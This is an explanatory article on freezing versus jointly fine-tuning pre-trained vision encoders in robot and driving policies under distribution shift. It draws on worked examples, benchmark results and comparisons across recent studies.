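# When an agent's pre-trained model should be fine-tuned together with its policy to cope with real-world distribution shift

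## What does it mean to freeze a pre-trained model or to fine-tune it with the agent?

Many robots, vehicles and software agents are built on a pre-trained model, a large network that has already learned from broad data such as internet images and text. Their builders add a smaller part that chooses actions. While the agent learns its task, they can freeze the pre-trained model, which keeps its weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) fixed and trains only the new part, or they can fine-tune both parts jointly. The choice matters most under distribution shift, when the agent later meets conditions unlike its training data. A frozen model can miss what the new conditions require, while joint fine-tuning can make the model less robust than it was before.

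A robot arm might learn to put away dishes in one kitchen and then go to work in another. Its encoder, the part of the pre-trained model that processes observations, turns each camera image into features, a list of numbers used in place of the image. A policy turns these features and an instruction such as "put the mug on the shelf" into movements. In the second kitchen, the worktop is darker, the camera hangs lower and the shelf is on the other side of the sink.

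### The two training problems

Write $o$ for an observation, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a$ for the action. The encoder $f$ has weights $\theta$ and outputs features $z = f_\theta(o)$. The policy head $\pi$, the newly added layers, has weights $\varphi$ and maps $z$ and $\ell$ to an action. Pre-training supplies the starting weights $\theta_0$. Let $D$ be the data from the agent's own task and $L$ the task loss, a number that grows as the agent's output gets worse. With a frozen model, training solves

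$$\min_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(o,\ell,a)\sim D}\big[L\big(\pi_\varphi(f_{\theta_0}(o),\ell),\,a\big)\big].$$

Joint fine-tuning starts from $\theta = \theta_0$ and solves

$$\min_{\theta,\,\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(o,\ell,a)\sim D}\big[L\big(\pi_\varphi(f_{\theta}(o),\ell),\,a\big)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the data. With a frozen encoder, training reduces the loss by updating only the modules that use its features. Joint training also updates the encoder, which changes what it extracts from an image. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) compares two policies built on the image encoder DINOv2 that differ only in whether the encoder is trained along with the modules after it.

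Joint fine-tuning can always leave $\theta$ at $\theta_0$, so its lowest attainable training loss is never higher than that of the frozen problem. But this guarantee applies only to $D$. If $D$ comes from the first kitchen, neither formula includes a term for the second kitchen.

In partial fine-tuning, the builder trains a subset of $\theta$, perhaps the last few layers, together with $\varphi$ and holds the rest at $\theta_0$. The problem is the frozen one if the subset is empty and the joint one if it includes all of $\theta$. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Zhou and Pattinson, 2025) compared several levels of fine-tuning and found that a partial one could keep the highest average performance under the most extreme visual shifts.

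### How the policy learns

Most of the robots discussed here learn by behaviour cloning. People steer the arm through the task, the builders record images and movements, and $L$ measures how far the policy's action lies from the recorded one. In reinforcement learning, the agent needs no recorded actions. It tries actions, receives a reward when it succeeds, and adjusts its weights to increase its expected total reward. The choice about $\theta$ is the same, except that training maximises expected reward instead of minimising average loss.

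Reinforcement learning needs so many trials that the consequences of freezing or fine-tuning the model are easy to see. *One Phase Is Enough* (2026) describes a robot policy trained in simulation on a frozen encoder. Freezing avoids backpropagation through a large network and lets training compute the features once and reuse them over several rounds of updates. It also keeps the encoder from specialising in the look of simulated images. However, a single summary vector per image was too coarse for precise manipulation, so the system also includes a small trainable module that draws on features from separate patches of the image.

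A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a vision-language model (a network that takes in images and text together) adapted to output robot actions. The same notation applies, but the pre-trained part now also takes the instruction as input and may have billions of weights. Some VLAs fine-tune this part and others freeze it. *Diffusion Trajectory-guided Policy for Long-horizon Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes RoboFlamingo as a fine-tuned vision-language model of 3 billion parameters with an added policy head. OTTER, a baseline in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), keeps its vision-language model frozen and trains a compact action module behind it.

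### Why freezing became common

In the early 2020s, most researchers who trained robots from images still trained the whole network from scratch on data from the robot's own environment. In *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control*, Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) tested whether an image model trained without any data from that environment could serve as a fixed perception module. They froze models pre-trained on ordinary photographs and trained policies on top by behaviour cloning in four simulated domains: indoor navigation, simple locomotion and control, a dexterous hand, and a robot arm in a kitchen. They compared these policies with one that received the true state from the simulator, such as exact positions, which a real robot seldom has.

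Every pre-trained model tested beat training from scratch on the same small data. In navigation, one off-the-shelf model matched the true state using features from its last layer. In the other three domains, no model did so without features from earlier layers, which keep more spatial detail. An encoder that combined three layers was competitive with the true state in all four domains and beat it in the kitchen.

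Parisi and colleagues made a strong argument for freezing because they used one encoder without training it further, and few demonstrations (25 to 100 per task outside navigation). But the shift they studied was between internet photographs and the simulator. In their kitchen tasks they varied the arm's starting pose but not the scene, so the results don't show what happens when the kitchen changes after training. They also left full fine-tuning to future work. Robot builders have since adopted it, and *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) calls fine-tuning the more typical approach in robot learning, though freezing uses fewer resources.

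### What can change between two kitchens

Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, sort shifts by what they alter for the policy. A shift is visual if the images change, semantic if the instruction changes, and behavioural if an expert would have to move differently. One shift can be several of these at once. Applied to the dish-sorting arm, the scheme looks like this:

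| Shift | In the second kitchen | Do the images change? | Do the right movements change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Dark worktop, warmer lamp | Yes | No |
| Viewpoint | Camera hangs lower | Yes | No |
| Objects | Wider mugs, an unfamiliar pan | Yes | Usually |
| Layout | Shelf on the other side of the sink | Yes | Yes |
| Dynamics | Heavier plates of the same look | No | Yes |

The last two columns help show which part of the agent could be changed to fix the problem. If the lamp changes, the old movements are still right, so an encoder that produced the old features from the new images would solve the problem without any change to the policy head. If the shelf moves, the agent needs new movements, and good features alone will not provide them. If the plates are heavier but look the same, no encoder can infer their weight from a still image before the arm lifts one.

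Training cannot fix some differences. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) classifies the gaps between a model and the machine it must run on by what can close them. If the camera in the second kitchen cannot see into the sink, and nothing in view indicates what is there, the arm has a sensing gap. It needs another camera, and more demonstrations will not help. If the onboard computer delivers each movement too late, the arm has a latency gap and needs faster hardware or a controller that tolerates delay. Local data can close only a distribution gap, which is a difference in appearance, scene structure or behaviour with the sensors and control loop unchanged.

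### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test feeds recorded images to the policy and compares its outputs with the recorded actions, without moving the arm. In a closed-loop test, the outputs drive the arm, in simulation or in reality, and each movement affects the next image. If the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left, the next image shows it in a position absent from the demonstrations, and the policy may err further. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) described how errors compound in this way in cloned policies. In effect, the agent causes its own distribution shift, even if it never leaves the first kitchen.

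Driving models can score very differently on the two tests. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on turns at junctions. On recordings, the plans of four models succeeded in 86–95% of cases under a strict rule. When the same models drove the car in simulators rebuilt from real driving logs, they passed 9–68% of the turns under a more lenient rule. The researchers also froze the vision encoder of a lane-keeping model and trained the layers after it, which hold 5% of the parameters. The model's pass rate in one simulator rose from 19% to 51% after training on driving logs, and to 76% after further training on situations that the policy had steered itself into. So the frozen features already held enough information for most of those turns, and much of what the policy lacked was experience of its own mistakes.

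Some open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving better than others. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found no significant relation between distance from the recorded route and closed-loop driving quality across seven methods. A newer open-loop score instead rates each plan on safety, comfort and progress, for instance on whether the car would collide or leave the road. Its rank correlation with closed-loop quality was 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That figure rests on eight methods, and the method ranked third on the open-loop score came fifth in closed-loop driving. The road test by Huang and colleagues is a more direct warning for anyone deciding whether to release a fine-tuned model, because their closed-loop check on a full-scale vehicle held back a fine-tuned model that had improved offline.

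Three benchmarks and one training dataset recur in the robot experiments. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) has 130 simulated manipulation tasks in four suites, with 50 human demonstrations per task. *CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) has 34 tasks in four simulated environments. The arm must carry out chains of five instructions, and scores usually give the average number completed. SimplerEnv, introduced in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024), runs policies trained on real robots in simulated versions of their set-ups, and its results correlate strongly with real performance. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) is the training dataset, with 76,000 real demonstrations (350 hours) from 564 scenes across 52 buildings.

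Standard LIBERO tests are in-distribution, meaning that the test conditions resemble the training data. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced an out-of-distribution version that changes the object layout, camera, starting pose of the arm, instruction wording, lighting, background or image noise. OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA, succeeded in 97.1% of the original tests and 92.4% of those with new backgrounds, but in only 59.7% with a moved camera and 37.2% with a different starting pose, differences that a single robustness score would mostly hide.

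### Known and unseen shifts

Coping with distribution shift can mean adapting to a known shift or generalizing to an unseen one. If the builder records demonstrations in a second kitchen, adds them to $D$, retrains the agent and tests it there, the shift is known, and the test measures whether the agent can adapt to it. If the owner replaces the lamp a month later, or the arm moves to a third kitchen, the shift is unseen. $D$ contains nothing similar, so success depends on whether what the agent learned happens to carry over. A method can do well on known shifts and badly on unseen ones, or the reverse.

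Researchers can use CALVIN, by Mees and colleagues, to study either question. They can train in all four environments and test in one of them, or train in three and test in the fourth. Both versions use the same simulated room for testing, but only the second tests an unseen shift. According to *DIVA* (2026), the official rules of LIBERO-Plus allow training on the standard demonstrations only, so it also tests an unseen shift. Some results, such as the DINOv2 comparison, answer neither question. The jointly trained policy in that comparison succeeded in 97.0% of standard LIBERO tests and the frozen one in 77.2%, but those tests were run under familiar conditions.

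How closely the tuning data match the shift also matters. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 policies under 42 kinds of shift. A version of OpenVLA-OFT whose tuning data included the LIBERO-Plus variations averaged 59.2% under the shifts that are fixed before the arm starts moving. Two versions tuned without those data averaged 58.9% and 59.3%. Tuning on one collection of shifts made almost no difference to the average on the other, although both collections include moved cameras and objects.

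Closely matched data did help. The researchers tuned another VLA, π0.5, on ten demonstrations for each of eight tasks, covering five families of shift. They then tested it on tasks left out of the tuning, under the same five families. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. About 15 of the 22 points came from one family, obstacles in the arm's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. Under changed camera calibration, success rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%, even though the tuning data included that shift.

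## Why can an agent with a frozen model fail when conditions change?

Suppose the dish-sorting arm keeps its encoder frozen and begins to miss mugs in the second kitchen. The encoder's features may include details irrelevant to the task, such as the brightness of the room, that the policy head has learned to depend on. Or the features may lack something the task requires, such as the exact gap between the gripper and a handle. These failures look alike from the outside but need different repairs. Retraining the head on new data can remove its dependence on brightness, but it can't recover missing information about the gap, because the head receives only the encoder's output.

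### Irrelevant detail in the features

Take a policy head that receives two features, the position $p$ of a mug and the brightness $b$ of the image, and outputs one number, the distance to move:

$$a = w_1 p + w_2 b + c.$$

The right movement is $p + k$, where $k$ is a fixed offset, so the action should not depend on brightness. But the builder recorded every demonstration at brightness 0.5, where the last two terms add up to $0.5w_2 + c$, and training can only make that sum equal $k$. Setting $w_2 = 0$ and $c = k$ fits the data perfectly, but so does setting $w_2 = 2$ and $c = k - 1$, and no test at brightness 0.5 can distinguish the two. At brightness 0.9 the sum becomes $0.9w_2 + c$, and the action is off by $0.4 \cdot w_2$. The first setting still makes no error, while the second is off by 0.8.

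The training procedure determines the head's final $w_2$. Plain gradient descent changes $w_2$ and $c$ in the ratio 0.5 to 1, because the brightness feature is always 0.5 during training. If both start at zero, they stop at $w_2 = 0.4k$ and $c = 0.8k$. The head now depends on brightness, although brightness never helped it predict anything. With an offset of 10 cm, the agent misses the mug by 1.6 cm under the brighter lamp.

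A few demonstrations at brightness 0.9 fix this. The head must then satisfy both $0.5w_2 + c = k$ and $0.9w_2 + c = k$, which forces $w_2$ to zero, and the encoder can stay frozen. Unfreezing the encoder without new demonstrations would not guarantee a fix, because brightness never varies in the old data, so the encoder can't learn from them to ignore it. Real encoders output hundreds or thousands of numbers, and many of these barely change across a few dozen demonstrations in one kitchen, so the head can have many weights that, like $w_2$, are poorly constrained by the data.

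A visual change can make a real robot fail almost every time, even when the movements it needs to make stay the same. In *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (2026), a two-armed robot using the Fast-WAM policy succeeded in 80.7% of trials on the original tabletop but in only about 1% on a blue or brown one. Training on deliberately corrupted images raised average success across four visual shifts from 15.3% to 68.0%. The experiment did not compare a frozen encoder with a tuned one, so it supports training on corrupted images but provides little evidence of how much freezing hurts performance.

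In the early 2020s, many researchers hoped to solve this problem in a different way, by pre-training a better encoder on videos of people handling objects. Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on 15 pre-trained vision models in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* They froze each model and trained small policy heads on ten demonstrations per task, for ten simulated tasks such as opening a microwave and hammering a nail. Then they changed the lighting or the textures, or added one, three or nine stray objects, and ran the policies without further training. They used three random seeds and two camera angles for each task, which gave 60 policies per encoder and 9,000 evaluations in all.

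R3M and VIP, two encoders built for robot control, beat the standard ones under the training conditions. When the scenes changed, the best encoder built for manipulation ranked seventh. An early version of MVP, another such encoder, dropped from about 40% success to under 7%.

Vision transformers process an image as a grid of patches and give each patch a weight, called attention. Among these models, the best predictor of robustness was how well the encoder's attention picked out objects. Burns and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, which is the area where the attention and the true object overlap divided by the total area they cover. Accuracy at classifying photographs was a weak predictor. This fits the brightness example, since a head has less opportunity to depend on the worktop if the features already separate the mug from it.

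In a real-robot test from the same work, the robot picked up a screwdriver in four of ten attempts with an encoder that had a high segmentation score, and never succeeded with MVP. The test varied the encoder's starting weights within a standard training recipe, and it is unclear from the description whether training then changed them. This makes the result weaker evidence about frozen models than the success rates suggest.

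*Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (2026) reports the same weakness in later encoders. Features that summarise a whole image, or describe it patch by patch, do not explicitly separate the task's objects from the background. Encoders that group the image into objects were more robust in simulation and on real robots.

Builders can also keep the encoder as it is and change how its features reach the head. The usual practice is to condense the image into one summary vector, which mixes the mug with everything around it. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Attentive Feature Aggregation*, replaced the summary with a small trainable layer. If each row of the matrix $F$ holds the features of one patch, the layer outputs

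$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q\,(F W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) F W_V.$$

Training adjusts the query vector $q$ and the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ along with the policy head, while the encoder stays frozen. The product inside the brackets gives each patch a score, and the constant $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores in a manageable range. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A patch with a low score contributes almost nothing to the output, whatever object it contains.

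Tsagkas and colleagues tested the layer on 14 frozen encoders and ten simulated tasks, with 25 demonstrations per task, and then randomised the lighting and the tabletop texture. Average success rose only slightly under the training conditions, from 63.1% to 66.4%, but tripled for several encoders under the shifts. However, CLIP and a vision transformer trained on labelled photographs did better with the ordinary summary, and R3M did slightly better with another pooling method.

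The researchers recorded 60 demonstrations of a real robot arm putting a small box into a tin, with nothing else on the table. They scored 20 attempts per condition, giving half a point for picking up the box and half for placing it. The two versions scored similarly on the bare table, with 87.5% for the ordinary summary and 85.0% for the new layer. With up to seven household items scattered around, the ordinary version scored 17.5% and the new one 75.0%.

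The encoder's weights were identical in both versions, so its features must have held enough information for the task, and the ordinary head depended on too much other information. The demonstrations contained no clutter, so the layer was never trained to ignore it. The gain came from the layer's structure, and the exceptions in simulation suggest that a builder can't count on the same gain with every encoder.

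### Missing information in the features

If the frozen model $f$ produces the same features for two observations, $f(o_1) = f(o_2)$, any policy head must give them the same action. Suppose the right actions are 0 and 1. The best compromise is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 for both observations, and neither a larger head nor more demonstrations will improve on it.

Features that are merely close cause a milder version of the problem, which *Value as Memory* (2026) calls soft aliasing. Let the features of two observations differ by $\varepsilon$ and the right actions by $\Delta$. Suppose also that the head is smooth, so that its output changes by at most $L$ times the change in its input. Its two outputs then differ by at most $L\varepsilon$, and the two errors must add up to at least

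$$\Delta - L\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $L = 10$ and $\Delta = 1$, the errors total at least 0.9. A steeper head (larger $L$) could separate the observations better, but it could also magnify every irrelevant change in the features, such as the effect of a new lamp. Compensating for missing information this way may therefore make the agent more dependent on brightness.

Features can also distort the task without losing anything. Take two inputs for which the true answer is 1 each time, while the frozen encoder outputs the features 1 and 0.5. A head with a single weight $v$ gives the answers $v$ and $0.5v$, and training minimises

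$$(v-1)^2 + (0.5v-1)^2.$$

The minimum is at $v = 1.2$, which gives answers of 1.2 and 0.6, with errors of 0.2 and 0.4. Joint training can also move the second feature from 0.5 to 1, and then $v = 1$ fits both inputs exactly.

A more flexible head, even one with just an added constant term, would also fit these two points, because their features still differ. A builder should therefore check whether the head is too small before attributing the failure to the encoder. But if the encoder has discarded the information, a larger head won't help. The core argument for joint fine-tuning is that recovering a distinction the encoder discards requires changing the encoder, unless the builder adds another encoder or sensor.

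Pre-training does little to make an encoder keep exactly the distinctions a robot needs. A new table texture changes much of the image but may not change the right grasp, while moving a block a few centimetres changes few pixels but can require a different approach. *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* (2026) therefore examines whether frames with similar features in a frozen model come from moments when the expert moved similarly. In one frame from a simulated alarm-clock task, the expert closes the gripper. The gripper also closes in the two frames with the most similar DINOv2 features, but it stays open in the two most similar according to DA3, another pre-trained vision model. A policy head using DA3's features would need to output opposite gripper commands for nearly the same input.

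Frozen DINOv2 features can fall short of what a policy needs. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, the policy with a frozen DINOv2 trailed the one trained jointly with DINOv2 by about 20 points even in familiar scenes. This gap doesn't prove that the frozen features lacked the necessary information, because a different head might have extracted more from them.

Features that were adequate in the first kitchen may not be adequate in the second. To check, a builder can keep the encoder frozen and retrain a sufficiently large head on examples from the new conditions. If the head fits those examples and also works on fresh ones, the features were good enough. If it cannot fit even its training examples, the problem is more likely in the encoder.

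Joint fine-tuning cannot recover information missing from the observation, such as the contents of a sink the camera can't see into. A single image may also fail to show what the arm has already done. Behavior cloning on frozen features commonly assumes that the current observation is enough to choose the next action, as *The Temporal Trap* (2025) explains. Suppose the arm hovers over a closed drawer both before and after it puts a cup inside. The two images match but the right actions differ, so the policy needs some memory of earlier steps, which tuning the encoder cannot provide.

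### An early test on a real robot

*Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the harsher real-world tests of frozen features. A robot had to put a fork into a container in an office kitchen. The 160 demonstrations varied one thing at a time, such as the fork's type or position, or the table's height or surface. The test then combined two changes that the robot had seen only separately, such as a different fork on a different surface.

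| Policy | Successes in 27 combinations |
|---|---|
| Frozen VC-1 | 0 |
| Frozen R3M | 2 |
| Whole network trained from scratch | 5 |
| Whole network trained, with earlier robot data added | 15 |

The policies with frozen encoders worked in the original set-up, so the combinations of changes caused their failures. They also moved more jerkily than the policies trained end to end. Even when the fork and the table surface changed, the pair of changes that alters the required movement least, R3M succeeded in only one of nine attempts.

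Most of the gap between 2 and 15 may have nothing to do with freezing. The best policy had also trained on BridgeData V2, a large set of robot demonstrations, but the frozen encoders and their heads had not. A fairer comparison is with the network trained from scratch on the same 160 demonstrations, where the gap is three to five successes in 27. That comparison is also imperfect, because the researchers computed the frozen features in advance, which would normally rule out the random crops and colour changes they used when training whole networks. R3M and VC-1 had also both come out by 2023, so the result shouldn't be assumed to hold for current encoders.

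### How small errors compound

A weakness in the features can look harmless on recorded data and still ruin a whole run. Let $e_t$ be the arm's distance from the demonstrated path after $t$ steps. At each step the policy adds a new error $\delta$, and the arm and policy together multiply the existing error by a factor $\rho$:

$$e_{t+1} = \rho\, e_t + \delta.$$

If the policy steers back towards the path, $\rho$ is below 1. If it does not respond to the drift, $\rho$ is 1, and if its reactions make the drift worse, $\rho$ is above 1. If each step adds a new error of 1 mm, then after 50 steps the arm is about 1 cm off with $\rho = 0.9$ and 5 cm off with $\rho = 1$, which is enough to miss a mug. With $\rho = 1.1$, the formula gives more than a metre. An open-loop test would record the same 1 mm in all three cases.

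A frozen encoder can affect both $\delta$ and $\rho$. When a new lamp shifts the features, the head adds a similar bias at every step, which increases $\delta$. When the features are the same for a gripper on course and one that is a centimetre to the left, the head outputs the same movement for both and never corrects the drift, so $\rho$ does not fall below 1. $\delta$ also grows as the arm drifts further from the demonstrations.

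*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error of a policy trained to copy an expert can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the physical system is stable. The instability comes from feedback between the system and the imperfect policy. Expert data that cover enough situations prevent this, even in unstable systems.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) analyses two remedies for compounding errors. With action chunking, the policy chooses several movements at once and carries them out before it uses a new observation. With exploratory data collection, the demonstrations deliberately include situations away from the ideal path. Both remedies leave the encoder unchanged, so compounding errors are a reason to unfreeze it only if the features don't capture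 the drift that the policy would have to correct.

### Where frozen features hold up

Frozen features often hold up better under distribution shift than encoders trained from scratch. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) trained policies to drive on rural roads on dry summer days, then changed up to three of five conditions: scene type, season, weather, time of day and other road users. The policies drove in closed loop in a simulator built from real recordings. Averaged over the changed conditions, policies using frozen features from pre-trained models succeeded in 84.0% (DINO), 86.4% (CLIP) and 88.5% (BLIP-2) of runs, compared with 57.2% for the best policy without such features. With three changes at once, the policies using frozen features stayed above 85%, while the best policy without them fell to 49.4%.

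The version with frozen BLIP-2 features scored only 60.6% on urban roads in otherwise familiar conditions. When Mallak and Maalouf added rural night driving to the training data, the score rose to 70.1%, although the encoder stayed frozen and the new data contained no towns. At least part of the failure therefore lay in how the head used the features. The pattern is hard to explain fully, because the original version did better in town at night (84.8%) and in the rain (80.7%) than on a dry day. BLIP-2 was also far too slow to steer a car, at about 2.4 seconds per decision. The DINO version took about 2.4 times as long as the policy without pre-trained features, which needed 17 milliseconds.

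Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, found a similar advantage indoors, but only for some encoders. Their agents learned by reinforcement learning to find an object, such as a bed, in one of five simulated houses. The researchers then changed the lighting, sky, objects, clutter and surface materials but kept the floor plan, object positions and starting points the same, so any drop in success came from changes that should not have mattered.

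| Agent | Success in the training house | Success after all changes |
|---|---|---|
| Planning agent, frozen DINOv2 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Planning agent, encoder trained from scratch | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| PPO, frozen DINOv2 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| PPO, frozen I-JEPA | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| PPO, encoder trained from scratch | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| PPO, frozen MAE | 0.92 | 0.25 |

PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that maps features directly to actions. The planning agent also learns to predict how its features will change and uses those predictions to compare possible moves. With either method, frozen DINOv2 features beat an encoder trained from scratch. Replacing the target object with another of the same kind cut the success of PPO with an encoder trained from scratch from 0.94 to 0.58, although this hardly changed the image as a whole. All the agents with frozen encoders stayed at 0.82 or above.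 New surface materials were much harder, lowering average success across all eight types of agent from 0.94 to 0.66.

The agents in the table differ in more than their encoders, for example in image resolution and in the number of trainable weights. Each house also had a single fixed target, so some agents may have memorised its location and used the walls and floors to work out their own position. More important for a builder deciding whether to fine-tune, this experiment and the driving one compare frozen pre-trained encoders with encoders that had no pre-training. They show that pre-trained features help when appearance changes, but not whether tuning those features would have helped or hurt.

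Frozen encoders differ too much in performance to be treated as one method. I-JEPA and MAE have the same architecture but were pre-trained differently, and one ended at 0.37 and the other at 0.25. DINOv2, a larger model pre-trained on more data, reached 0.66 with the same algorithm. An encoder that does well in one setting may not be the best choice in another. In 2023 tests by Burns and colleagues, a small version of DINOv2 did worse than the original DINO, both before and after the scenes changed.

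## Do agents perform better when the model is trained with the policy?

To measure the effect of freezing, researchers have to start two policies from the same pre-trained encoder, then train the encoder in one and freeze it in the other. In most such experiments with robot arms, the policy with the trained encoder succeeded more often, often by a wide margin, even in a scene absent from the training data. In one manipulation experiment and one driving experiment, the policy with the frozen encoder did better. This conflict probably has more to do with how well the jointly trained policies were tuned than with whether the test conditions were familiar.

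### Freezing the vision encoder of a VLA

*VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) uses the same method to turn several vision-language models into robot policies. Each model receives one camera image, the instruction and an extra trainable input called an action query. A small policy head converts the model's output for this query into a short sequence of movements. These additions make up less than 1% of the parameters, so a policy's success depends almost entirely on the vision-language model. The policy gets no readings from the arm's joints and has to find the arm's position in the image, which probably demands more of the encoder than usual.

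The researchers trained each policy twice, once with all weights trainable and once with the vision encoder frozen. They then tested the policies under two unseen shifts. The first test used the version of CALVIN with an unfamiliar fourth environment. The second used SimplerEnv, where policies trained on BridgeData V2 were given 24 trials on each of four tasks.

| Model | CALVIN, encoder trained | CALVIN, encoder frozen | SimplerEnv, encoder trained | SimplerEnv, encoder frozen |
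|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL-3B | 3.856 tasks | 2.855 tasks | 48.0% | 23.95% |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 4.057 tasks | 2.823 tasks | 46.75% | 25.5% |
| PaliGemma-1 | 3.506 tasks | 0.495 tasks | 55.25% | 13.25% |

With 96 trials, chance alone can move a SimplerEnv score by about five points, far less than any of these gaps. The number of trainable parameters doesn't explain them either. With its encoder frozen, the 7B model still had 7.6 billion trainable parameters, twice as many as the whole 3B model, but it did much worse than the fully trained 3B model on both tests. Freezing the word embeddings, the vectors that represent input text, made little difference. It lowered scores by at most 0.18 tasks on CALVIN and 3 points on SimplerEnv, and one model gained about 2 points.

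Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for the gaps. The encoders had learned mostly from photographs, so they might handle rendered images badly. Alternatively, their features might suit questions about an image but lack information needed to control a robot arm. The SimplerEnv results already count against the first explanation. Those policies trained only on real images, so training the encoder could not have adapted it to rendered ones, yet it doubled the success of the smaller Qwen model.

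To separate the two reasons further, the researchers added a training stage before they built the policy. They converted the movements in BridgeData V2 into discrete tokens, which a language model can output like words. Then they trained Qwen3VL-4B to produce the right tokens for a real image and an instruction. They trained only the language part in one version, and the vision encoder as well in another. They built a policy from each version and trained it with the encoder either frozen or trainable. The table gives success on SimplerEnv.

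| Added training on robot movements | Encoder frozen in policy training | Encoder trained in policy training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 56.3% |
| Language part only | 28.0% | 56.3% |
| Language part and vision encoder | 45.7% | 59.4% |

Training only the language part on movements barely helped. When the encoder was trained on them too and then frozen, the policy scored 18 points higher, which closed almost two-thirds of the gap to the ordinary jointly trained policy. Every image in the added stage was real, so the encoder cannot have learned from it what rendered images look like. This suggests that the frozen encoder's main problem was a lack of information needed for control, more than the use of simulated images. It also means that a frozen encoder can work much better if earlier training has taught it what the task requires. The rise from 56.3% to 59.4% in the last column is a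 difference of three trials in 96, which is too few to show that the added stage helps when the encoder keeps learning.

The added stage used the same recordings as policy training, so the encoder may also have benefited from seeing this robot's tables, objects and camera angle. Other results suggest that familiarity with robot images is not enough. Zhang and colleagues trained vision-language models on tasks such as pointing to a place in an image or judging distances in robot scenes. One model became about 20% better at pointing, but none of the policies built from these models beat the one built from the original model on CALVIN. *Kepler-Encoder-v0.1* (2026) offers indirect support, though its experiment tested no policy. It describes an image encoder that was trained further on robot video without action labels. A simple predictor of contact scored 0.69 on the encoder's features before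 this training and 0.67 after.

*OpenVLA* (2024) introduced an influential open vision-language-action model and reported an earlier case of this problem. Kim, Pertsch and colleagues noted that vision-language models usually performed better with a frozen vision encoder, but their robot policy needed the encoder to be fine-tuned. They suspected that the pre-trained features lacked fine spatial detail.

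### What the encoder gains from training

*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* supports that suspicion with a 48.9-million-parameter policy, small enough to change one part at a time. On familiar LIBERO tasks, the frozen DINOv2 encoder scored 77.2%, about 20 points below the jointly trained one. An encoder with the same architecture but random starting weights scored 78.1% when trained with the policy, so freezing the DINOv2 encoder cancelled the whole advantage of pre-training.

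The researchers also tested how well the visual features could predict the right movements. They held the trained network fixed up to the part that generates actions, then trained a small probe to predict recorded movements from the features. The probe's $R^2$, the share of variation in the movements that it could predict, was 0.81 with the trained encoder and 0.24 with the frozen one. The frozen encoder scored low even though, in both versions, the features first passed through a trainable layer that condenses each image. As with the policy head, a more powerful probe might have extracted more information. Each score comes from a single training run.

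The choice of vision encoder can matter much less once the encoder is trained with the policy. *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* (2026) compares several vision encoders while keeping the language encoder and policy head the same. DINOv3 succeeded 32.6% of the time when frozen and 55.6% when trained, and all the trained encoders scored between 51.8% and 55.6%. But the choice still mattered in the compact-policy experiments, where an older type of network pre-trained on labelled photographs reached only 74.5% even after joint training, less than the frozen DINOv2.

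Training may help by arranging the features so that situations that call for similar movements lie close together. Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Alignment*, measured this on 6,000 robot recordings from DROID. For each recording $i$, they took the model's features for one image and the instruction, and found the $k$ recordings with the most similar features, $F_i$. They also found the $k$ recordings in which the arm moved most similarly after the chosen moment, $M_i$. In its simplest form, the alignment score is the average overlap between the two sets across all $N$ recordings:

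$$\frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|F_i \cap M_i\right|.$$

The published scores use a normalised version of this measure with $k = 10$. Xie and colleagues applied it to two policies they trained with the VLM4VLA recipe, one with a frozen encoder and one with a trainable encoder. Freezing the encoder lowered the alignment score by 41%, from 0.0245 to 0.0144, and success on SimplerEnv by 40% in relative terms.

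The original vision-language model had an alignment score of 0.0188 before any robot training, so training the rest of the model around a frozen encoder left its output features less aligned with movement than before. Too little training is an unlikely cause, because the policy with the frozen encoder performed best after 30,000 steps and the other after 10,000.

Across 12 VLAs, alignment and success had a linear correlation of 0.72. This doesn't establish that better alignment causes better control. The VLA with the lowest alignment score, a version of π0, still succeeded more often than four of the others.

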